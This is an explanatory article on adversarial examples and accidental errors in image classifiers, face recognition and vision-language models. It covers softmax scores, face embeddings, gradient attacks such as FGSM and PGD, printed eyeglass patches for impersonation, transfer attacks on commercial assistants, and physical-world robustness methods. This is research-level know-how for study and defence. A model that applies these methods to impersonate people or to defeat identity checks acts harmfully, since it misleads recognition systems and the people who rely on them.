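# Adversarial and unusual misclassifications by image recognition and face recognition systems

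## How a system chooses a label or an identity

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) reports that a face recognition network identified a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in most photographs of him wearing glasses with a pattern printed on the frames. The researchers had trained the network to recognise ten people, including him and Jovovich.

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Classifiers and face recognition systems sometimes make mistakes that look absurd to a person. Some of these mistakes happen because somebody altered the picture or the scene to cause them, but others happen with ordinary photographs and no attacker. In both cases the system produces its answer through the same few steps of arithmetic, and much of the strangeness comes from those steps.

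### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Sharif and colleagues resized every face to 224 by 224 pixels, so their network took in 150,528 numbers per picture.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes on a new list. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer for as many of the training pictures as possible. By the last layers, the network has reduced the picture to a much shorter list of numbers, called its features. Sharif and colleagues took the first 37 layers of an existing 39-layer network, which other researchers had trained on about 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 celebrities,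 and trained a new ending for it with about 40 pictures of each of their ten people. The resulting network correctly identified 97.43% of the test pictures they had held back.

In the usual design the final layer holds one set of weights for each class. It multiplies the features by those weights and adds up the products, which gives one score per class. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into numbers between 0 and 1: it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With three classes that scored 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the calculation runs like this:

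| Class | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.66 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.24 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | 11.212 | 1.00 |

The class with the highest softmax score is the answer, here the cat.

Doubling all three raw scores keeps their order the same but raises the cat's softmax score from 0.66 to 0.86. The calculation doesn't measure the chance that the picture shows a cat, so 0.66 can't be read as a 66% chance. The only way to find out whether answers with a softmax score of 0.66 are right two times out of three is to count how many are correct.

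### When no class on the list fits

Softmax scores sum to 1 whatever the picture shows. Subtracting 5 from each score in the table gives −3.0 for the cat, −4.0 for the dog and −4.9 for the fox. If a low score means a poor fit, all three classes now fit far worse. Softmax still gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. The classifier therefore has to label a photograph of a bicycle as a cat, a dog or a fox, and the softmax score for that label can be very high if its original score is far enough above the other two.

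Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on 100 bird species and tested it on pictures of those species and 100 others. The system could reject a picture if its top softmax score fell below a threshold, but it still accepted 16.3% of the unlisted birds as one of the listed species. Among the unlisted birds that scored 0.9 or more, it accepted 44.2%.

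A better network did not solve the problem. On pictures of aircraft, Chen and colleagues replaced an older feature extractor, ResNet50, with a newer one, DINOv2. The share of listed aircraft that the system both accepted and named correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. Among pictures of unlisted aircraft that scored 0.9 or more, the share it wrongly accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. The benchmark is hard by design because its unlisted classes resemble the listed ones, so these figures don't measure how often a system mistakes a bicycle for a cat.

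The refusal rule in these tests is the standard remedy. *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes its general form, in which the system scores how familiar the picture is, answers with the top class if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise answers "unknown". When the system uses the softmax score for this, the rule assumes that pictures of unlisted things will score low. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), this assumption fails in practice because the range of unlisted things is enormous and because a deliberately altered picture can score high.

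Chen and colleagues' stricter method also tests whether the picture's features lie close to those of the training pictures for the winning class. It cut wrong acceptances among high-scoring unlisted birds from 44.2% to 19.8%, but it also rejected 41.1% of the birds that were on the list, compared with 23.8% for the plain threshold.

### From a face to a match

A classifier can manage a list of ten names, but a border agency or a phone maker can hardly retrain one each time somebody enrols, so most face recognition systems now compare faces with one another instead of sorting them into classes. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then turns and scales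 the face into a standard position. For the network in *FaceNet* (2015), alignment raised accuracy on a common test of face pairs from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors. A network then reduces the aligned face to an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar faces lie close together. Finally, the system compares two embeddings and applies a threshold.

In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) describe an influential face recognition method. It uses five facial points to position the face, crops the image to 112 by 112 pixels and produces an embedding of 512 numbers. They train the network as an ordinary classifier, with one class for each person in the training set, about 85,000 people in one of the collections they used. They then remove the final layer, leaving a network that can produce embeddings for people who were not in the training set.

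The embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, and training adjusts the directions of the arrows. Each person in the training set has a reference arrow, and the score for that person depends on the angle between it and the picture's arrow. For the correct person, the training procedure lowers the score by adding 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle before computing the softmax. The correct person can then still score highest only if the arrows for their pictures point in nearly the same direction, well away from everyone else's. In Deng and colleagues' training runs, the angle between a face's arrow and its own reference arrow started near 90 degrees and ended near 30.

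After training, the system measures the similarity of two faces by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 512 and a stored face were at (0.6, 0.8), a new photograph at (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it, and another at (1.0, 0.0) would have 0.6. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the system would accept the first photograph as the same person and reject the second. *FaceNet* uses the squared distance between the arrowheads instead of the cosine. For arrows of length one, this distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank pairs of faces in the same order from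 most to least similar.

Training a face recognition system separates the vectors that represent different people in the training set. It usually separates those of people outside the set too, but this is not guaranteed for any particular pair. Two people who look quite different can end up with vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and the system then reports a match without checking for a resemblance that a person would recognise.

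The threshold affects two kinds of error. The system can declare that two different people are the same person, which is called a false match, or it can fail to match two pictures of one person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more failures to match. *FaceNet* defines the false accept rate as the fraction of different-person pairs in the test that the system accepts as the same person.

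Sharif and colleagues' results illustrate the tradeoff between rejecting wrong identifications and keeping right ones, although their thresholds apply to softmax scores, not cosines. For the ten-person network, a threshold of 0.85 accepted no wrong identifications on the test pictures and kept 92.31% of the right ones. For a second network with 143 people, a threshold of 0.90 accepted 0.4% of wrong identifications and kept 92.01% of the right ones. Rejecting all wrong identifications on the second network left only 41.42% of the right ones.

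### Three tasks under one name

"Face recognition" covers three different tasks, and it helps to know which one a reported error belongs to.

The ten-person network classified faces among enrolled people, with one class per person. Without a threshold, it gave everyone in front of the camera one of the ten names. It would always misidentify someone who was not enrolled, with or without the glasses, so a wrong name would not have shown that the glasses worked. For this reason, Sharif and colleagues included the researchers who would wear the glasses in the training set.

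In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the system compares a new face with the stored face of the person the user claims to be and decides whether they match. Phones do this when they unlock by face recognition.

In a one-to-many search, the system compares a new face with every face in a stored gallery and ranks them by similarity. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) explains that the search returns a top-ranked identity, and that a threshold traditionally determines whether to accept that the person is in the gallery. Galleries can be very large, and the same paper cites a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. NIST's 2019 reports on one-to-many search distinguish two ways of using the result. In investigation, the threshold is zero, so the system returns its best candidates however weak they are,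 and a person has to review them. In identification, the threshold is above zero, so the search may return no candidates. An investigative search, like softmax, always ranks some candidate first, even if the person sought is not in the gallery.

### Errors by design and errors by accident

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. The attacker starts with a picture *x* that the model labels correctly and looks for a change *δ* such that the model gives a wrong answer for *x* + *δ*. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder.

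Researchers limit the size of *δ* because an unlimited change could simply replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Many studies set a perturbation budget, written *ε*, which is the most that any pixel value may change. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 picture can rise or fall by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Other studies cap the overall size of the change instead. For a printed object, the natural limit is its area, within which the colours can change a great deal.

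In face recognition, the two aims are called impersonation, which means being taken for a chosen person, and dodging, which means not being recognised as oneself. (Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation".) On a system that compares embeddings, an impersonator has to raise his similarity to the target's stored face above the threshold, while a dodger has to lower his similarity to his own stored face below it. On the ten-person classifier, a dodger succeeds if he is labelled as any of the other nine people.

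Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel affects each score. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the outputs, which may include scores or only labels. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance the architecture but not the weights. NIST treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test and considers black-box attacks more practical. An adversarial example made for one model often works on another, which is known as transfer, so a black-box attacker can prepare the picture on a substitute model and then try it on the real one.

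Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 makes it misclassify 500 of those. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 40%. A stronger attack within the same budget could lower the robust accuracy but never raise it. NIST notes that researchers have a history of publishing defences after weak tests that stronger attacks later broke.

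Many deliberate deceptions need no calculation. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or using pictures or videos of someone else. Presenting such an artefact to the camera is called a presentation attack, and checking that the camera is seeing a live, undisguised face is called presentation attack detection.

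Other errors occur without anyone trying to cause them. A classifier may give a bird that is not among its labels the name of one that is, or a face recognition system may rank a stranger as the top match in a gallery. Such errors can have serious consequences. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, at least nine wrongful arrests after false face matches had been documented in the United States by March 2026.

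A low rate of accidental errors doesn't show that a system can resist deliberate attacks. At a threshold of 0.85, the ten-person network never accepted an impostor who wasn't trying to fool it, but it still identified the man in the printed glasses as Milla Jovovich in 48.48% of his photographs.

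## Small pixel changes and abstract patterns that produce a chosen wrong label

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly. They changed the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet then labelled the pictures "ostrich". The average change across 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps out of 255. The researchers picked their printed examples at random, so these weren't just a few photographs that were unusually easy to get misclassified.

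### Finding the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Write *f* for the classifier and *l* for the wrong label that the attacker wants. They looked for the smallest change *δ* to the picture *x* that meets two conditions:

- *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *l*
- every pixel value of *x* + *δ* lies between 0 and 1

The second condition ensures that the result is a valid image. The size of the change, written ‖*δ*‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

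The loss is a better guide for this search than the label, because it can show progress before the label changes. The loss is the number that training is designed to reduce, and for a classifier with softmax scores it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the score for a given label. In the earlier example, where the cat scored 0.66, the dog 0.24 and the fox 0.10, the loss for "fox" is 2.30. If a small change to the pixels raises the fox's score to 0.11, the loss falls to 2.21. The answer is still "cat", but the attacker now knows that the change went in the right direction.

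Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a sum of two terms:

*c*‖*δ*‖ + loss(*x* + *δ*, *l*)

The number *c* sets how heavily the search penalizes changes to the picture. If *c* is too high, the search barely changes the picture and the label stays correct, while a value that is too low changes the label but alters the picture more than necessary. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the attacker searches for the value of *c* that gives an adversarial example as close as possible to the original. For a deep network, the result is approximate, and a smaller change may exist.

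To minimise the sum, the search requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each input number increases. A computer calculates the whole list by working backwards through the network from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the rates of change layer by layer. Training uses this same calculation, known as backpropagation, to adjust the network's weights, whereas an attacker uses it to adjust the picture while keeping the weights fixed.

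Random changes are far less effective than calculated ones. Szegedy and colleagues also used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Calculated changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left the digits easy to read, and the classifier got none of them right.

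### One step along the gradient

The search by Szegedy and colleagues is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for each picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method.

Suppose that the attacker wants to raise the loss for the correct label *y* and may change each pixel value by at most *ε*. Write *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on for the entries of the gradient. For small changes, the new loss is approximately

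loss(*x* + *δ*) ≈ loss(*x*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*δ*ₙ

The attacker can choose each *δ* separately, so the best plan is to make every product as large as the budget allows. Where *g* is positive, the attacker adds *ε* to the pixel value, and where it is negative, the attacker subtracts *ε*. In one line:

*δ* = *ε* × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to *x*)

With gradient entries of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and *ε* = 0.01, the pixel changes are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss rises by about 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.008. The size of an entry affects how much its pixel's change raises the loss, but not how far the pixel moves.

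This attack is untargeted. A targeted version calculates the loss for the label the attacker wants and shifts every pixel value in the direction that lowers that loss.

In their best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with a softmax score of 0.577. After one step with *ε* = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with a score of 0.993. The two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern of changes, enlarged and shown on its own, looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with a score of 0.082.

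The change was about as large as the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the researchers applied it to the network's 32-bit input values, and it is too small to alter the 8-bit picture. An attacker who can only supply ordinary image files would therefore need a slightly larger change.

A simpler classifier shows how such small changes can add up. Suppose that it has no layers between the pixels and the scores, so that each score is just a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture. For each of these numbers, subtract the panda's weight from the gibbon's. If these differences average 0.001 in absolute value, moving one number by 0.007 in the helpful direction shifts the balance towards the gibbon by 0.000007 on average. Moving all of them shifts it by

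150,528 × 0.001 × 0.007 ≈ 1.05

If the panda's score was 1.0 ahead, the gibbon's is now 0.05 ahead and the label changes. If each number instead moved up or down by 0.007 at random, most of the effects would cancel. Assuming the weight differences are all the same size, the typical shift would be about 0.003, nearly 400 times smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues write the shift as *εmn*, where *m* is the average absolute weight and *n* is the number of inputs. The shift grows with *n*, even though no pixel value changes by more than *ε*. They considered this the main reason adversarial examples exist, but later researchers have disputed that explanation.

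GoogLeNet is not a weighted sum, and it responded much more strongly to the altered panda image than the model in the worked example did to its altered input. To go from a panda score of 0.577 to a gibbon score of 0.993, the difference between the two raw scores must change by at least 5.2.

The method also worked on many other images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate on ordinary test digits was 1.6%. With *ε* = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate rose to 99%. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a deeper network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered pictures at *ε* = 0.1, and the wrong labels had an average softmax score of 0.966.

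### Many small steps

The fast gradient sign method relies on the gradient at the original picture. As the picture changes, the gradient changes too, and a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it a few steps later. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking several small steps and calculating the gradient afresh after each one:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
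2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that the sign of its gradient gives.
4. If a value has moved further than *ε* from the original, return it to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4, the projection, keeps the pixel value within the budget. If a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each update changes the value by 2, four upward updates bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the method resets it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next update lowers it to 106.

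In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured how much more effective an attack becomes when it takes more gradient steps. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on attacked pictures to make it harder to fool, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under an attack with one gradient step, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Testing with only one step would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points.

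Restarting the attack from different points also helps the attacker. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a similarly trained network for handwritten digits, it still classified 93.2% of images correctly after 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

An attack of this kind could still miss the worst change within the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of pictures and ran the attack on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses for any one original were nearly equal. They conjectured from this that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than projected gradient descent. They acknowledged that their runs might have missed a few isolated and much worse changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes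 projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

### Patterns with no photograph underneath

All these attacks keep the altered picture close to a photograph. Without this requirement, the attacker's problem is easier, because any picture that scores high for the chosen label will do. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced such pictures for a version of AlexNet that sorts images into 1,000 classes (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014).

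Their main method kept the best picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these pictures, altered it at random and showed the result to the network. If the new picture scored higher for any class than that class's current best, the new picture replaced it. The method needs only the network's scores, not its gradient or weights.

The result depended on how the pictures varied. In one version, each picture started as random static, and its pixels changed independently. After 20,000 rounds, the median softmax score across the 1,000 classes was only 0.22, but the pictures for 45 classes scored 0.99 or more while still looking like static.

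In the other version, each pixel's colour was calculated from its position by a small formula that combined functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so the images tended to have symmetrical and repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds the median score was 0.88, about as high as for real photographs, and many patterns scored 0.9999 or more. Nguyen and colleagues judged that a person who didn't know the label would not guess it from the picture.

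The patterns still contain some features of the chosen class. The one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A person who knows the label can often guess what raised the score. Details that separate one class from the others were enough, so the search didn't need to produce a whole object. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the score often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to it.

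The search did worst on dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues offered two possible explanations. One is that the network's labels include many breeds, so a pattern that raises the score for a Japanese spaniel is likely to raise it for a Blenheim spaniel too. Because softmax scores sum to 1, neither score then gets close to 1. The other is that the network was trained on so many images of dogs and cats that it learned them better.

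They also made patterns by starting from the average of the training photographs plus a little noise, then using the gradient to raise the chosen class's score until it reached 0.9999. Most of these pictures were also unrecognisable.

Fooling simpler classifiers may not require even this much searching. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network for handwritten digits. In 98.35% of cases it gave some digit a score above 0.5, and the average score in those cases was 0.928. Of the wrong labels, 45.3% were "5" and none were "8". They also added one gradient step to a noise image to obtain a particular label on CIFAR-10. This worked every time for frogs and trucks and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class.

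### Pictures that fool more than one model

How often an adversarial example transfers from a substitute model to the real one depends on the size of the change and on how similar the two models are.

Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST to test whether digits altered to fool one network would also fool others. They split the training digits into two halves of 30,000 and trained two networks of different designs on the first half. On the second half, they trained a third network with the same design as the first. Then they altered the test digits just enough for the first network to get every one wrong, and gave those digits to the other two. They repeated the test with the same changes enlarged, and compared the effects of both sets of changes with those of random noise of equal size.

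| Network | Errors with the smallest sufficient change | Errors with the enlarged change | Errors with random noise as large as the enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, for which they made the changes | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different design, same training digits | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same design, different training digits | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that made one network misclassify images rarely caused errors in the network trained on different digit images. Enlarging the changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised that network's error rate from 5.9% to 43%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

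Different models can also give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to make adversarial images of digits, then tested them on a much simpler classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this to different models learning similar weights when trained on the same task, so a change that works against one model tends to work against another. They also averaged the answers of twelve networks to see whether individual weaknesses would cancel out. The averaged answer was wrong 91.1% of the time when the attack targeted all twelve networks, and 87.9% of the time when it targeted only one.

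The abstract patterns transfer less reliably between designs. Nguyen and colleagues tested patterns made for one network on another that differed only in its random starting weights, and the second network chose the same label for 64.4% of them on average. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the figure was 20.7% in one direction and 17.3% in the other, still far above chance with 1,000 possible labels.

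Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial images made on an unsuitable substitute network may hardly transfer to the target network. Their hardened CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate against a seven-step attack that used its own weights, and 64.2% accurate against images made on a separately trained copy. Against images made on a version with ordinary training, it was 86.0% accurate, almost matching its 87.3% on unaltered images.

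### Vision-language models in 2026

Many newer systems don't choose from a list of classes. A vision-language model, for example, takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Its image encoder reduces the picture to a series of embeddings, called visual tokens, which a language model uses to write the answer. An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so that its visual tokens resemble those of a photograph of a cat. As with a classifier, the attacker uses the gradient to find which way to change each pixel.

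Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, used this attack on Qwen3-VL, a model whose weights anyone can download. They matched the visual tokens of the original and target pictures position by position and tested 469 pairs. An attack succeeded fully only if the model, when asked in separate conversations, named the target as the main object, said the target was in the picture and said the original object was not.

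| Budget | Model confirms the target object | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The gap between the columns comes largely from answers that mix the two pictures. In one example, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps, and the model described a tabby cat lying on the steps. They also tried pushing the model directly towards writing the target's name. With this method, full success stayed at around 24% from 4/255 upwards, mainly because the model's answers still included the original object when they asked about it.

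On video, Zhang and colleagues fully succeeded on 35.9% of 128 pairs at 1/255, a budget that lets each pixel value change by only one step. The videos and photographs came from different collections, so the comparison doesn't prove that video is easier to attack.

These are white-box results, and the researchers did not test whether the pictures still work after compression or resizing, or on other models. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

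Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models through the image encoder alone, which holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters, depending on the model. The maximum change to any pixel value ranged from 0.05 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 to 51 out of 255. The attacks changed the meaning of the model's description in at least 93% of cases on every model. Making the description match a randomly chosen target picture worked less often, in 41% to 47% of cases on Granite-Vision and about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

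A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust. Zini and colleagues reached only 9.2% targeted success on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with a budget of about 13/255. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL and had full success in 66.1% of cases with a smaller budget of 8/255. The two teams chose their picture pairs differently and used different criteria for success, but Zhang and colleagues also matched the pictures token by token and ran 500 steps of optimisation, compared with 50 for Zini and colleagues.

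Attackers don't have the weights of commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they rely on transfer. They usually make the picture on an open image encoder, with a budget of 8/255 or 16/255. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports results at 16/255 against three models that were already old by then:

| Model | Wrong description | Description matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 79% |
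| Gemini 2.0 | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 67% | 26% |

An earlier attack had reached the target on Claude 3.5 in only 7% of cases.

Such attacks also work on newer models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests a new attack on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, another name for this kind of system.) With 1,000 pairs of pictures per model, the attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. On GPT-5.6 Luna, success rose from 25.0% to 55.7%. The improvement was much smaller on Claude Opus 5 (7.3 percentage points) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.9).

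There is some evidence of progress between model generations. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that the small GPT-5 models resisted attack better than the small GPT-4.1 models. That test altered both a picture and its caption and asked the model whether the two matched, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing pixels. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna are also a reason for caution, because it looked fairly resistant to one attack but much less resistant to a better one in the same test.

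These attacks can also work through the ordinary browser versions of commercial systems. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Some other attacks only partly worked. One meant to make the systems identify a bird as a pair of scissors only shifted their descriptions towards metallic or scissor-like features.

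## Printed patches and solid objects that are mistaken for something else

When an attacker puts a printed picture or a painted object in front of a camera, the printer, the light and the camera all affect the pixel values that the model receives. The attacker controls only the colours on the surface, whereas in an uploaded image file they can set every pixel value. Faint changes to the colours are often lost before they reach the model, so most attacks on real objects use patterns that anyone can see.

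### Why faint changes get lost on the way to the camera

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles to fooling a classifier with a physical object. The lighting and the camera's distance and angle vary. A printer can't produce every colour and gets others slightly wrong. The camera's sensor may not register a very small change. Many attacks on image files also alter the background, which an attacker can't control in the physical world.

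A small change of viewpoint can weaken the attacker's pattern because the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels. Suppose the attacker raised one pixel's value by 8 and lowered its neighbour's by 8. If the picture shifts by 0.3 pixels, the first pixel blends 70% of its old value with 30% of its neighbour's, so the change shrinks from 8 to 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2. A shift of half a pixel reduces the change to zero.

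*Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) describes an altered picture of a tabby cat that the classifier Inception v3 labelled "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top answer again. In a picture 300 pixels wide, that enlargement moves the edges by only 0.3 pixels.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how many adversarial examples still fool a classifier after they are printed. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the same classifier. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures. They compared three gradient attacks: a single step away from the correct label, many small steps away from it, and many small steps towards the label with the lowest score. The last produces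 the strangest mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

They also calculated a destruction rate. It counts only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share that it labelled correctly again once they had been through the printer and the camera. With a budget of 16/255, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
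|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many steps towards the lowest-scoring label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The third attack was the most effective on the files and the least effective on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps find subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. Changes made with smaller budgets were generally less likely to survive. At a budget of 4/255, the destruction rate was 46.7% for the single-step attack and 90.3% for the third attack.

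To test whether the most convincing adversarial examples survive best, Kurakin and colleagues selected pictures for which the wrong label had a softmax score of at least 0.8. At 16/255, the destruction rate of the single-step attack fell to 5.1%, but that of the third attack rose to 87.5%. The researchers think that many-step attacks often reach such high scores through delicate combinations of pixel values that don't survive a photograph.

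To find out which part of the process destroys adversarial examples, they applied simple distortions to 1,000 altered image files. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from the first two attacks and fewer than 20% of those from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the many-step attacks. This fits the arithmetic above, since darkening every pixel slightly leaves the differences between neighbours almost intact, while blur averages them away.

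The researchers took the photographs in conditions that favoured the attacks. They pointed the phone almost straight at the page in ordinary indoor light, and software used printed codes in the corners to straighten and crop each picture, so the viewpoint changed very little.

### Searching over many views at once

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, a method which searches for a single pattern that produces the wrong label on average over many simulated photographs from different viewpoints.

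Write *x* for the original picture, *x*′ for the altered one and *y* for the label that the attacker wants. A transformation *t* is one random set of distortions, for instance a rotation by 12 degrees, slightly dimmer light and some camera noise, and *t*(*x*′) is the picture that the classifier would then receive. The attacker chooses *x*′ to maximise

E*ₜ*[ log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

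E*ₜ* is the average over the transformations the attacker chose to allow for. *P* is the softmax score for the wrong label, so the first term is higher for patterns that keep this score high across views. The second term is a penalty for how different the altered and original pictures look after the same transformation, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

An attacker might compare two candidate patterns across four views. The first pattern gives "rifle" a score of 0.99 in the first view and 0.01 in the other three, while the second gives it 0.60 in all four. Optimising for the first view alone would select the first pattern. Expectation over transformation selects the second, because its average log score over the four views is −0.51, compared with −3.46 for the first. The logarithm penalises very low scores heavily, so a pattern that fails completely in some views ranks poorly.

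Because the program cannot try every possible view, at each step it draws a random batch of transformations, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern using the average. For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering: the program wraps a flat colour pattern around a 3D model and calculates what a camera would see from a random position. For a given position, each pixel of the view is a weighted sum of pixels in the flat pattern plus a constant, so the program can easily calculate the gradient for the pattern itself. Athalye and colleagues used the average of 40 views at each step, at least 8 of them new.

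The researchers first tested 200 combinations of a 3D model and a randomly chosen wrong label in simulation. On average, Inception v3 gave the chosen label in 83.4% of the simulated views, although the rate was much lower for some combinations. For two objects they planned to 3D-print, they added variations in lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. Brightness, for example, could range from half to double the normal level.

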